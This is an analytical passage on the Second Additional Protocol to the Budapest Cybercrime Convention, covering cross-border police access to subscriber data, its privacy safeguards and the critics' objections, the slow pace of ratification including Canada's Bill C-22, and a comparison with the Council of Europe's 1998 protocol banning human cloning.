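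They argued first that a name can be highly sensitive, because police often already know what an anonymous person has written or shared and lack only the identity. In *Benedik v. Slovenia*, the police knew what the user of an IP address had been sharing online and asked the internet provider who the subscriber was. The provider gave them the name and address of the applicant's father. The European Court of Human Rights found that the name could not be separated from what the police already knew, and that the law offered "virtually no protection from arbitrary interference". It ruled against Slovenia because the law was unclear and lacked safeguards, without deciding whether identifying the subscriber was proportionate.

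The groups also pointed out that some countries require their own police to get a judge's permission before obtaining certain subscriber information. Under Article 7, these countries would have to let their companies give the same information to foreign authorities that had no such permission.

Their third concern was that the company cannot tell a proper order from an abusive one, because it receives no account of the facts and no proof of reasonable grounds for suspicion. The foreign authority cannot enforce the order by itself, but the groups expected companies to find a document called an "order" hard to refuse. *Who decides?*, a law-journal note, raised similar concerns about speech and privacy and urged the United States to reject the draft. Privacy groups also wanted the European Parliament to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the protocol was compatible with EU law, according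 to EDRi's *New Cybercrime Protocol will undermine our privacy*.

The drafters wrote in their commentary that subscriber information "does not allow precise conclusions" about people's private lives, and that disclosing it may be less intrusive than disclosing other data. The groups had asked them to delete that passage, but it remained in the final version. The drafters also explained that they had not required a statement of facts because the facts are confidential in most investigations and the authorities may be unable to share them with a private company.

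The protocol handles oversight mainly by letting each state choose how much to have. A state can demand notification, require supervision by a prosecutor or other independent authority, and block individual orders. If a company refuses, the foreign authority has to go through the company's own state. Separate articles on human rights and personal data also apply.

The critics have the better argument about how sensitive a name is when the person has spoken anonymously. The drafters considered the name by itself, while the court in *Benedik* considered it together with what the police already knew. In the fraud case above, the name reveals little except who took the money, but Article 7 applies in the same way to a journalist's anonymous source.

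How much oversight an order gets depends on the declarations each state makes. In Hungary and Costa Rica, a public prosecutor's office can examine every order. In a state that makes no declarations, the company receiving an order may be the only one to examine it. The commentary also advises states to limit refusals, and a prosecutor's office may be less inclined to object than a court because its own work depends on foreign help.

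Sending every request through Article 8 would solve most of this, because the company's state would see the facts and apply its own law each time. But government offices would again have to process every request for a name, which was part of the original problem.

### The right to opt out

A state that objects to direct orders can reserve the right not to apply Article 7. Foreign authorities then cannot send orders directly to companies in its territory and must use Article 8 or ordinary mutual assistance. The state's own investigators cannot send direct orders abroad either, which is a significant drawback for a country whose police mostly need data from foreign companies.

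A state can also make a narrower reservation for "access numbers", such as telephone numbers and IP addresses, if disclosing them would conflict with fundamental principles of its legal system. This option suits countries that protect IP addresses as traffic data. EFF and its partners objected that the reservation does not cover the most sensitive step, attaching a name to a number the police already have.

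States can make either reservation only when they sign or ratify, so a country whose courts later decide that subscriber information needs a judge's approval can no longer make one. It also cannot withdraw from Article 7 alone. But it can introduce notification at any time and use it to stop individual orders, so its position is less fixed than the critics suggested.

Some researchers doubt that the new tools will help investigators much. In *The promise and pitfalls of the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention*, Davies and Kennedy-Mayo examined how the protocol would work in the EU and the UK for non-content data outside emergencies. They concluded that it was unlikely to achieve its aims, because national laws differ, data protection rules may conflict with it and enforcement is weak. They also warned that it could complicate informal arrangements under which companies already share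 data. The usefulness of Article 7 will depend largely on how often companies answer requests, and there will be no evidence of that until the protocol is in force.

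## Are the 2022 protocol's privacy and human-rights safeguards strong enough?

Two articles of the Second Protocol protect the people whose data investigators obtain. Article 13 leaves human rights mostly to each state's own law, and Article 14 adds common rules on personal data. These rules help most where a state's own privacy law is weak. But two states can agree to replace them with weaker ones, and a state usually cannot impose stricter conditions on the data it sends abroad.

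### Article 13 and national law

Each state's use of the protocol's powers must be subject to safeguards in its own law, and that law must adequately protect human rights and liberties. This rule follows Article 15 of the Budapest Convention and includes proportionality, the principle that an intrusion on someone's rights should go no further than its purpose justifies. But the Council of Europe explained in its commentary that each state applies this principle according to its own law.

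People's protection therefore depends on which country receives their data. In May 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, noted in its comments on the draft that all the convention's parties had joined the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. Several had not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody could take them to the European Court of Human Rights, and several had not joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The EDPB wanted Article 13 itself to mention proportionality, but the final text does not.

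### What a state must do with the data it receives

In the earlier fraud example, a prosecutor in state A obtained a seller's name and address from a messaging company in state B. The 15 paragraphs of Article 14 of the Council of Europe's treaty text limit what state A can do with that information.

The prosecutor can use the data in the fraud case and for any other purpose that is not incompatible with it. The Council of Europe listed related civil and administrative inquiries, disclosure to private litigants and even disclosure to the news media as ordinarily compatible. A consumer protection agency in A could therefore receive the seller's name, but it would also have to follow Article 14. A needs prior authorisation from B to send the name to a third country. B can also give this authorisation through general rules agreed in advance.

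A may keep the data only as long as necessary. Its law must either set fixed retention periods or require regular reviews of whether A still needs the data. A must keep the data secure and be able to show how it has used the data. If a leak creates a significant risk of harm, A must normally tell both B and the seller.

A must have appropriate safeguards, especially against discrimination, to process sensitive data such as data on someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual life. It cannot refuse the seller bail based on software output alone unless A's law authorises this and he can ask for a human to intervene.

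A may never notify the seller personally that it has his data. It can instead publish a general notice, for instance on a government website, that explains the legal basis, how long it keeps data, who receives them and how to complain. The seller can ask for a copy of his data and have mistakes corrected, but A can restrict access to protect an investigation, and can reply without confirming that it has a file on him.

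If A breaks these rules, the seller must have effective remedies in and out of court, though not every remedy has to be available for every violation. A also needs at least one independent authority that can investigate, handle complaints and take corrective action. This authority can be part of the ministry it oversees if it is free from instructions in individual cases.

### When two states can use other rules

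Article 14's detailed rules are a default and do not apply if both states have joined a comprehensive agreement on data protection in criminal matters, and processing under that agreement complies with both states' data protection laws. The Council of Europe's examples are Convention 108+ (the modernised Convention 108) and the EU-US "Umbrella Agreement" on data exchanged for law enforcement.

Without such an agreement, two states can still decide together to use "other agreements or arrangements". Article 14 sets no minimum standard for these and does not require them to be public. The commentary only encourages states to announce them.

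EFF and its partners objected in August 2021 that a "secret informal arrangement with no meaningful safeguards at all" could qualify, and urged the Parliamentary Assembly to seek deletion of both exceptions. The EDPB had made the more modest request that another agreement apply only if it protected privacy at least as well as the protocol. The final text kept both exceptions and did not add the EDPB's condition.

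The Council of Europe replied that states need flexibility. The critics overlooked that a transfer under an informal arrangement, unlike one under the default rules, does not automatically count as complying with the sending state's data protection law. An EU country that accepted a weak arrangement would still have to satisfy EU law.

That limit offers little protection where the sending state's law is weak. For a direct order, the sending state is where the company is located, regardless of where the user lives. If a resident of France has an account with the company in B, A and B can agree on weak rules for her data without consulting France.

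The groups also feared that police officers setting up a joint investigation team could waive Article 14 in the team's own agreement. This now looks unlikely, because the commentary confirms that Article 14 applies to joint teams, and the article lets states, rather than their investigators, choose other rules. But no provision expressly prohibits such a waiver, so the final text only partly met the objection.

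### How a state can stop sending data

Suppose country B believes that country A's police regularly pass data to a third country without authorisation. If the default rules apply, B needs substantial evidence of a systematic or material breach, or of an imminent material one, before it can suspend transfers to A. It must also give reasonable notice and consult A for a reasonable period, and it can suspend transfers only if the consultation fails. One mishandled file is normally not enough to justify suspension, and the person affected has to use the remedies A provides.

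B can suspend transfers provisionally, and consult afterwards, if the breach creates a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, or of substantial damage to their reputation or finances. A can suspend its own transfers in return only if it has substantial evidence that B broke the rules on suspension. B must resume transfers once A has remedied the breach. A keeps the data it has already received, but must still treat it as the protocol requires.

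EFF and its partners wanted the paragraph on suspending data transfers deleted because it sets a far higher threshold for suspension than EU law does and could stop data protection authorities from blocking transfers themselves. The EDPB welcomed the option to suspend transfers but wanted suspension to cover data already sent as well. The final text resolved neither objection.

The substantial-evidence threshold is hard to meet when the breach happens inside A's police force, because most of the evidence will be there too. B must already have substantial evidence when the consultation starts, so it cannot use the consultation to look for proof. B can more easily act on a defect in A's legislation, which it can read. The commentary accepts that a state may be in material breach if its law lacks a required safeguard.

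### Does Article 14 satisfy EU law?

EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only if this does not undermine the protection they have there. In a February letter to the European Parliament, the EDPB (2022) insisted that protection under the protocol must be "essentially equivalent" to protection under EU law. Article 14 instead requires every state to treat the default rules as sufficient and not to demand further authorisation. A state sending data can sometimes attach conditions in an individual case, but not general data protection conditions, such as requiring the receiving state to have a specialised data protection authority like those in the EU.

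The EDPB had objected to this in 2021, when it asked that sending states have the right to demand additional safeguards. The drafters did not grant that right. The later letter expressed regret that they had not made clearer which conditions a state may still impose.

According to the Council of Europe's commentary, states need legal certainty to exchange data predictably. If every state could add its own general conditions, investigators might face different conditions in each country, which is one of the problems the protocol was meant to avoid. The European Commission described the safeguards for privacy and personal data as strong, according to the summary of its proposal on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. Sauer, a Commission official, argued more generally in *Budapest Convention, Second Additional Protocol* that data protection also benefits law enforcement and is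 a right that states may restrict if the restrictions are proportionate.

These are good reasons to have a common standard, but they don't show that this one is equivalent to the EU's. The protocol's statement that its own rules are sufficient doesn't settle the matter, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that an international agreement cannot override fundamental rights in EU law. If the court ruled against the protocol after EU countries had ratified it, they would have treaty obligations they could not lawfully carry out. EDRi (2022) therefore wanted the court's opinion before ratification.

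A second dispute concerned IP addresses that change from one day to the next, which EU law may treat as traffic data. The EDPB cited a 2020 judgment under which authorities can access retained traffic data only to fight serious crime, and only after review by a court or an independent administrative body. A direct order under Article 7 does not have to meet either condition.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had raised the same concern a month earlier. Its *International cooperation to fight crime should comply with EU law* (2022) recommended that EU countries use the reservation for access numbers, so that these requests would go through a state authority. The EDPB agreed, although the Commission had proposed that EU countries not make the reservation. The EDPS and EDPB also wanted each country to choose a court or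 other independent body to review direct orders.

The final text partly met this objection by allowing, but not requiring, a state to solve the problem itself. *CoE Treaty on E-evidence Open for Signature* (Wahl, 2022) reports that the EDPS nonetheless welcomed the treaty's many safeguards and the absence of any provision letting police access data directly.

### The "lowest common denominator"

EFF objected more broadly that the protocol makes police powers mandatory and most safeguards optional in order to attract states with weak human-rights protection. It argued that the weakest safeguards will often prevail as a result. EDRi's *New Cybercrime Protocol* (2021) named Turkey, Morocco and Azerbaijan among the potential members.

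Calling the safeguards "optional" is accurate for the extra checks on direct orders, which apply only if a state asks for them, but less accurate for the data protection rules in Article 14. A state can avoid those rules only if the state sending the data agrees, so the protection is weakest when both states prefer lower standards.

The Council of Europe did not deny that it wanted wide membership. When it presented the adopted text in December 2021, it described the safeguards as strong but explained that they had to work in the legal systems of all parties. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE, 2021) had acknowledged a dilemma, because the fight against cybercrime needs as many states as possible.

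To raise the standard, EFF suggested admitting only states that had signed Convention 108+. It and its partners also proposed a milder version, which would have let a state refuse to apply Articles 6 and 7 to countries that had not ratified that treaty. The drafters adopted neither. The first proposal would have excluded the United States, where many of the companies that investigators want to reach are based, and the protocol would have lost much of its value. The second, which left the choice to each state, would have been a reasonable compromise, though EU countries that used it against the United States could not have used those articles to reach companies there.

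### Smaller changes that critics requested

The European Data Protection Board made most of the remaining requests in May 2021, before the drafters had finished. The final text met few of them in full.

| Request | Made by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all biometric data that identify a person as sensitive | EDPB, 2021 | Left standing: only data "considered sensitive in view of the risks" count |
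| Tell the sending state before sharing data with another domestic authority | EDPB, 2021 | Left standing |
| Normally give people access to their data free of charge | EDPB, 2021 | Left standing: charges must only be reasonable |
| Protect privileges and immunities, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality | EDPB, 2021 | Left standing: Article 14 has no rule on this |
| Let people find out whether an authority has their data | EDPB, 2021 | Partly met: an access request may reveal this, but the authority can decline to confirm it |
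| Make remedies available to everyone affected, in every party | EDPB, 2021 | Partly met: each state must offer remedies, but the text does not specify to whom |
| Have oversight authorities in different states co-operate | EDPB, 2021 | Partly met: the commentary encourages it |
| Ensure that local authorities carry out a joint team's searches under local law | EFF, 2021 | Met |

The request about remedies matters most, since the other rights in Article 14 do little for someone who cannot enforce them. If A misuses a foreigner's data, she will probably have to complain in A, under A's procedures. If those procedures are open only to citizens or residents, she could argue that A has breached the protocol, but she would first need to find a body that would hear her complaint.

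### Could outsiders influence the draft?

Critics also objected to how the T-CY had drafted the treaty. The T-CY held six rounds of consultation, and outsiders could comment on some provisions early. The Consultative Committee of Convention 108 gave its views on direct orders in its *Opinion on the provisional text and explanatory report* (2019). The EDPB contributed in November 2019 and again in early 2021.

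The T-CY did not publish the data protection rules until 14 April 2021, more than three and a half years into the negotiations, and it allowed three weeks for comments. It did not publish the draft commentary on Article 14, so the EDPB could offer only a preliminary assessment. The T-CY approved the protocol about six weeks after publishing the rules.

On 8 June, EDRi, EFF and 40 other organisations asked the Parliamentary Assembly for more time, according to EDRi's *Civil society warn against rushed global treaty for intrusive cross-border police powers* (2021). EFF complained that rights groups had been "largely sidelined". The Assembly did not give its opinion until 30 September, which gave EFF and its partners time to send it 20 recommendations in August. But by then the negotiators had agreed the text among themselves, and reopening it would have been much harder.

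The complaint is justified for Article 14, but less so for direct orders, which had been through earlier rounds of consultation. Even so, a longer consultation might not have produced a different treaty. The EDPB made its main points before the T-CY approved the text, and the drafters still rejected most of them, apparently because they disagreed with the EDPB about how much freedom a sending state should have.

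### Preparing to use the protocol

The Council of Europe is now helping governments prepare, partly through CyberSPEX, a project that helps EU countries join and implement the protocol. The Council of Europe (2024) reported in December that a small group of well-advanced EU countries had discussed the protocol's provisions in depth, in an exchange among governments and experts. It has also announced an exchange on co-operation between the public and private sectors.

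The protocol leaves governments to settle some practical questions for companies, such as how to tell whether an order from abroad is genuine. The EDPB asked for more detailed requirements on security and authentication, but the final text only allows states and companies to require "appropriate levels" of both. Companies will also need a way to learn that their government has suspended transfers to a particular country. The commentary encourages governments to announce suspensions but does not require them to, so a company that has not heard about one could keep answering that country's orders.

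## Who has joined the two protocols, and why have other parties stayed out?

By June 2026 the Budapest Convention had 82 parties. Fewer than half had joined the First Protocol, and 36 had neither signed nor joined it. Most had signed the Second Protocol, but only four had ratified it, one short of the five it needs to enter into force. The question for the Second Protocol is why so few signatories have ratified it.

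### Membership in late 2026

The counts for the convention and the First Protocol come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The counts for the Second Protocol come from the Council's web page on that protocol.

| | Budapest Convention | First Protocol | Second Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 28 January 2003 | 12 May 2022 |
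| Ratifications needed | 5, including 3 member states | 5 | 5 |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | 1 March 2006 | Not yet |
| Months from opening to entry into force | 31 | 37 | More than 54 so far |
| Parties | 82 | 38 | 4 |
| Signed but not ratified | 2 | 9 | 48 |
| Parties as a share of the convention's 82 | 100% | 46% | 5% |
| Date of count | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Late November 2026 |

The convention is still gaining parties. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) listed 78 a year earlier, and New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe and Vanuatu have joined since. Ireland and South Africa have signed but not ratified. In June 2026 another 13 states held invitations to accede, including Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico and South Korea. Invitations can expire, as Burkina Faso's did in December 2024 and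 Niger's did in April 2025. China, India and Russia are neither parties nor among the invited states.

None of the four newcomers has signed either protocol. The share of the convention's parties that have joined the First Protocol therefore fell from 48% in June 2024 to 46% two years later, even though Rwanda and Malta joined it in that time.

### Why the First Protocol is mostly European

Of the First Protocol's 38 parties, 33 belong to the Council of Europe. WIPO's treaty database lists the other five as Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal. Among parties to the convention, 73% of Council members (33 of 45) have joined the protocol, compared with 14% of other states (five of 37). Australia, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States have not signed it. Canada, Italy and Türkiye have signed but not ratified.

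The United States has the best-documented reason for staying out of the first protocol, its constitutional protection of speech. Other governments seem to have had related difficulties. The Council of Europe held a webinar on the protocol in February 2023, and the programme on its web page *First Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* included both freedom of expression and the domestic legal problems that states face when they consider joining.

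South Africa signed the protocol in 2008 but cannot ratify it without also ratifying the convention, which it has not done.

Neither reason fits Austria or Belgium. Both signed in January 2003 but have not ratified. Both punish Holocaust denial under their own laws, so they are unlikely to object to the protocol on principle. They probably have not ratified because they would gain little from it. Since 2008 an EU law has required member states to punish public incitement to racial hatred or violence, as well as some forms of genocide denial. Both countries already have the convention's investigative powers, so ratification would mainly make extradition and co-operation with the other parties easier, which may not be enough for their parliaments to make time for it.

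A long delay is not always a refusal, though. Sweden ratified 18 years after signing, Iceland 19 and Malta 22.

The T-CY now puts more effort into the Second Protocol than the First. According to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026), the committee encouraged parties to join the First Protocol but asked them to ratify the Second "as soon as possible".

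### Fifty-two signatures, four ratifications

Twenty-two states signed the Second Protocol on the day it opened. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 52nd signatory in November 2025, and no other state had signed by late November 2026. The signatories make up 63% of the convention's parties. The 30 parties that have not signed include Australia, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye and four EU countries (Cyprus, Denmark, Poland and Slovakia).

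Serbia ratified the Second Protocol in February 2023, nine months after signing it. The Council of Europe's *Japan becomes 2nd state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2023) announced the next ratification that August, 15 months after Japan signed. No other state ratified for two and a half years. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) records Hungary's ratification in February 2026, 31 months after it signed, and its *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026) records Costa Rica's in April, 46 months after it signed. Serbia has also joined the First Protocol, which the other three have not signed.

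The First Protocol attracted fewer signatures than the Second but more ratifications over the same period. Four and a half years after it opened, about 30 states had signed it and 11 had ratified it. Much of the conduct it requires states to criminalize was already a crime in many European countries. A government that ratifies the Second Protocol may have to choose the offices that will handle requests, give foreigners rights over their data, and change its privacy law so that companies can answer foreign police.

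Slow ratification is also common among treaties of this kind. The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, and by December 2026 it had 96 signatories and three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). But that convention has been open for signature for only about a year, while the Second Protocol has been open for more than four.

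The T-CY has made bringing the protocol into force a top priority for 2026 and 2027 (Council of Europe, *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027*, 2025). In June 2026 it endorsed standard forms for requests and orders under Articles 6 to 9, so investigators won't each have to design their own. But the T-CY depends on voluntary contributions, and the project that supports its work had funding only until January 2027.

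If a fifth state ratified in December 2026, the protocol would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost 59 months after it opened.

### New domestic law, and Canada's attempt to pass it

The need for new legislation is the best-supported explanation for the delay. Between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with the Second Protocol since it opened, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Serbia and Japan finished quickly. Canada signed in June 2023 but has been delayed by the unpopularity of the legislation.

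Canadian police generally need a warrant or other lawful authority to get the subscriber information behind someone's internet use from a provider. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Spencer* (2014) that people have a privacy interest in it. To exchange such data under the protocol, Canada needs suitable powers for its own police and a legal basis for companies to answer requests from foreign police.

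The government first put the new powers into Bill C-2, a June 2025 bill that would also have changed immigration law. It did not publicise the link with the protocol. Justice Canada officials acknowledged at a technical briefing on 9 June that certain provisions were meant to let Canada implement and ratify the protocol, according to *Unspoken Implications* (2025), an analysis by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group. More than 300 organisations demanded the bill's withdrawal, and the government shelved it in October 2025, according to OpenMedia, a digital rights group that was among them.

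The public safety minister reintroduced the powers in Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026. According to the summary on the Parliament of Canada's *C-22* page, Part 1 modernises the rules on gathering and producing data during an investigation. Police could, for example, demand without a warrant that a telecom company confirm whether someone has an account. Part 2 covers what companies must be able to do for investigators, and its encryption provisions caused much of the later argument.

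The House of Commons passed the bill in June after the government cut the debate short (Global News, *Liberals dismiss 'tinfoil hat' privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*, 2026). On 25 November, a Senate committee made 11 amendments. One added a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate", over the objections of the bill's sponsor and police witnesses. The committee kept the duty to retain metadata (data about communications, as opposed to their content) and rejected a proposal to limit it to data companies already collect. A motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

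The full Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. It had first voted 49 to 13 against an amendment to stop the government from using Part 2 to make companies decrypt information or weaken encryption. Geist (2026) complained in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the bill's supporters had given inconsistent reasons for opposing that safeguard. The bill has gone back to the House of Commons, which must consider the Senate's changes.

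Most of this argument was about duties to retain metadata or break encryption, which the protocol does not impose. The government tied the protocol's prospects to a much bigger dispute by putting such measures in the same bill. A narrower bill might have passed sooner.

One objection did concern the treaty itself. Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (Citizen Lab and CCLA 2026) told a House committee that the bill appeared to prepare for the Second Protocol and a data-sharing agreement with the United States. They asked the committee to suspend its study of Part 1 until the government complied with its own policy on presenting treaties to Parliament. This request is reasonable, because members of Parliament were voting on new police powers without a proper chance to examine the foreign access those powers might later support.

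ABlawg (2026), a University of Calgary law blog, described Canada's current rules as "scattershot" and noted that they had not been meaningfully reformed in almost two decades. It added that, by signing the convention and the Second Protocol, Canada had committed itself to modernising them. This is right for the convention, which Canada has ratified, but too strong for the protocol, which it has only signed.

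### Why EU countries had to wait until 2023

Only states can be parties to the protocol, so the EU cannot join. But the protocol covers matters on which the EU has its own laws, so member states needed the EU's permission to join. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, authorised them to sign on 5 April 2022, a few weeks before the protocol opened. Permission to ratify took longer because the European Parliament had to consent first, which it did on 17 January 2023. The Council of the EU (2023) announced its decision on 14 February.

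The authorisation procedure therefore explains why no EU country ratified in the protocol's first nine months, but not why only Hungary has ratified in the nearly four years since the decision. Eighteen EU countries had signed by the time of the decision, and 22 have now signed.

### Do the EU's own e-evidence rules compete with the protocol?

In July 2023 the EU adopted a regulation and a directive on electronic evidence. The regulation lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU country order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data, including the content of messages. The directive makes providers that offer services in the EU name an establishment or a legal representative there to receive such orders. Governments had to put the directive into national law by 18 February 2026, and the regulation was due to apply from 18 August 2026.

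Officially, the two systems complement each other. In its activity report on the Bucharest office that runs its cybercrime projects, the Council of Europe (2026) explained that EU authorities can use the EU rules among themselves and the protocol with non-EU countries. Training also covers both systems, as in a Milan course that 150 Italian judges and prosecutors attended in autumn 2026.

The EU rules and the protocol still overlap. An American company with European customers must have an address in the EU to receive these orders, so a French or Italian prosecutor can often send it an order without using the protocol. Unlike the protocol, the EU rules also came with deadlines. A justice ministry with few legislative drafters would naturally deal with the EU rules first. This is an inference from the incentives, and Hungary is a partial counterexample because it ratified the protocol less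 than two weeks before the directive's deadline.

Neither EU explanation seems to account for much of the overall lack of ratifications. Of the 48 signatories that have not ratified, 27 are outside the EU. Three of the 30 non-EU signatories have ratified, compared with one of the 22 in the EU, but that difference is too small to mean much.

### CLOUD Act agreements, the United States and the United Kingdom

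The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the American government to make agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other. These agreements can cover the content of messages, which the Second Protocol offers only in emergencies. A country whose police mostly need data from American companies may therefore get more from a bilateral agreement.

The United Kingdom's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States took effect in October 2022, and Australia's in January 2024. Australia has not signed the Second Protocol, and the United Kingdom has signed but not ratified it, which fits the idea that an agreement makes the protocol less urgent. But the British government signed on 30 November 2022, about eight weeks after its agreement took effect, so it evidently still saw some use in the protocol. One possible reason is that a CLOUD Act agreement does not help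 investigators get data from a company in Japan or Costa Rica.

As a general explanation this one is weak. Most signatories have no such agreement and have not ratified either.

Canada has also been seeking a CLOUD Act agreement. Bill C-22 is meant to help it join a different data-sharing arrangement, but Salgado (2026), in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs*, argued that the bill's powers would weaken security and could keep Canada from getting the CLOUD Act agreement, which he considers its most important tool for modern investigations.

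The United States signed the Second Protocol on the day it opened. Its free-speech objection to the First does not apply, because the Second creates no offences. American investigators probably have less to gain from it than most, since many of the largest providers are in their own country, but the government would benefit because each direct order that a company answers is one fewer request for officials to process. The delay in ratifying is not unusual for the United States, which took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention and signed the Second Protocol about four and a half years ago.

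### What the counts leave out

A state can copy a treaty's rules without joining it. According to the Council of Europe's activity report, 134 states had updated their laws to make computer crimes punishable in line with the convention by December 2025, when it had only 81 parties. At least 53 states had adopted such laws without being parties. That gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the Council of Europe was assessing its own influence, in a report on an office that helps countries write these laws, and "in line with" can cover anything from a close copy to a loose resemblance. CADE estimated that about 85% of countries draw on the convention when drafting their laws.

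The same could happen with the Second Protocol. If Bill C-22 becomes law and Canada never ratifies the protocol, Canadian police will have their new powers, but the table above will not change. A state cannot gain a right to other countries' co-operation by legislating alone. Canada could allow its companies to answer orders from Japan, but Japan would have no duty under the protocol to let Japanese companies answer orders from Canada.

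Nor does membership show how much a party has accepted, since both protocols allow reservations.

The counts also give every state equal weight, which is misleading for a treaty about getting data from companies. Any fifth party would bring the number of pairs of states connected by the Second Protocol to ten. Little would change for investigators in the first four states if the fifth were Fiji, but if it were the United States, and it accepted direct orders, those investigators could send orders to many of the world's largest providers.

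## How have other treaties used protocols to regulate new technology?

The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on human cloning bans a single technique, whereas neither Budapest protocol bans a technology. The cloning protocol supplements a human-rights treaty, as an AI protocol would. Russia has proposed a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention that would add crimes negotiators refused to include in 2024. It is an attempt by one state to recover what it lost in negotiating the main treaty, which is not how either Budapest protocol began.

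### A cloning ban within a year of Dolly

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They had used nuclear transfer, which replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of another animal's cell. Nobody had cloned a mammal from an adult before, and governments began to worry that someone would try to clone a person.

The Council of Europe had just finished a treaty that did not mention cloning but to which a ban could be added. The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature that April in Oviedo, Spain. It prohibits genetic changes intended to pass to a person's descendants and the creation of human embryos for research. It also prohibits using fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex, according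 to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*.

By autumn the Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee was examining a draft ban, listed as the *Draft additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). The protocol opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than 11 months after the news about Dolly. Laurance reported in *The Independent* that the Council called the protocol "Europe's response to the threat" of human cloning.

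Ratification was slower. The protocol needed five ratifications, including four from member states, and entered into force on 1 March 2001. The Oviedo Convention itself took effect only in December 1999, after the protocol had opened for signature.

### What the cloning protocol prohibits

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) is about two pages long. Article 1 prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead. The word "seeking" suggests that the ban also covers failed attempts.

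"Genetically identical" means having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus. A clone made by nuclear transfer also inherits a few genes from outside the egg's nucleus, so without this definition a scientist could argue that the clone was not identical to the original. The definition also covers splitting an embryo to make twins, but the ban does not apply to fertility drugs that happen to result in twins.

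The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) argues that cloning would treat a person as an instrument and let someone else decide that person's genetic make-up in advance. It also argues that everyone has an interest in keeping the combination of their genes essentially random. It adds that even if someone could one day clone a person without using them as an instrument, that would not be enough to justify cloning.

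The drafters of the cloning protocol avoided the more divisive question of cloning embryos for research. The protocol permits the cloning of ordinary cells and tissue, and the drafters left the use of embryonic cells to a planned protocol on protecting embryos, which the Council of Europe never adopted. They also let each state define "human being", and the Netherlands declared when it signed that it understood the term to mean a person who has been born. On that reading, a laboratory could clone an embryo for research without breaking the protocol, as long as it did not try to produce a baby. The Oviedo Convention's own ban on creating embryos for research would still apply to its parties.

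The protocol is linked to its parent convention more simply than the First Protocol is. Under Article 3, states that have joined both the protocol and the Oviedo Convention treat the ban as an additional article of the convention, so all the convention's provisions apply to it, including the duty to provide appropriate sanctions. Article 2 rules out the exceptions that the convention allows for some other rights, such as those to protect public health. But a state can leave the protocol with about three months' notice.

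### Why the United Kingdom and Germany stayed out

Nineteen states signed the protocol on the first day. About two dozen states, all members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, compared with about 30 for the Oviedo Convention. Canada, Japan and the United States helped to negotiate the convention and could have signed it, but did not.

The United Kingdom and Germany both opposed human cloning, but neither has ratified the convention, so neither can ratify the protocol.

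In January 1998 the British government welcomed the cloning ban but said it was still consulting on the convention. It gave the same answer in the House of Lords in April 1999, according to the UK Parliament record, and added that British law and practice already reflected the protocol's principles. Britain never signed, and the usual explanation is that the convention bans creating embryos for research, which British law had allowed under licence since 1990. A state may make a reservation for a conflicting law it already has, but this would not have covered more permissive laws passed later, such as Britain's 2001 change to allow more kinds of embryo research.

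Germany mainly objected that the convention was too permissive. Under strict conditions, it allows research on people who cannot consent, even if they will not benefit directly. This was especially sensitive in Germany because Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners and disabled people. Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention, according to a note in *Council of Europe Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine and Explanatory Report*.

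Germany had already banned cloning in 1990, so staying out made little difference to its law. British ministers had assumed that a 1990 law protected Britain too, but in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the British law did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. Parliament passed a specific ban within weeks. Higher courts later disagreed with the judge.

Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The protocol is at most part of the reason, because the technique is also difficult and dangerous, and many countries outside the protocol have their own bans.

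### The crimes that UN negotiators left out

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. In 2014, a Russian official and an academic argued that the convention violated state sovereignty by allowing cross-border investigations, according to OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals*. Russia circulated its own draft at the UN in 2017, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, and in December 2019 it persuaded the General Assembly to start negotiating a global treaty.

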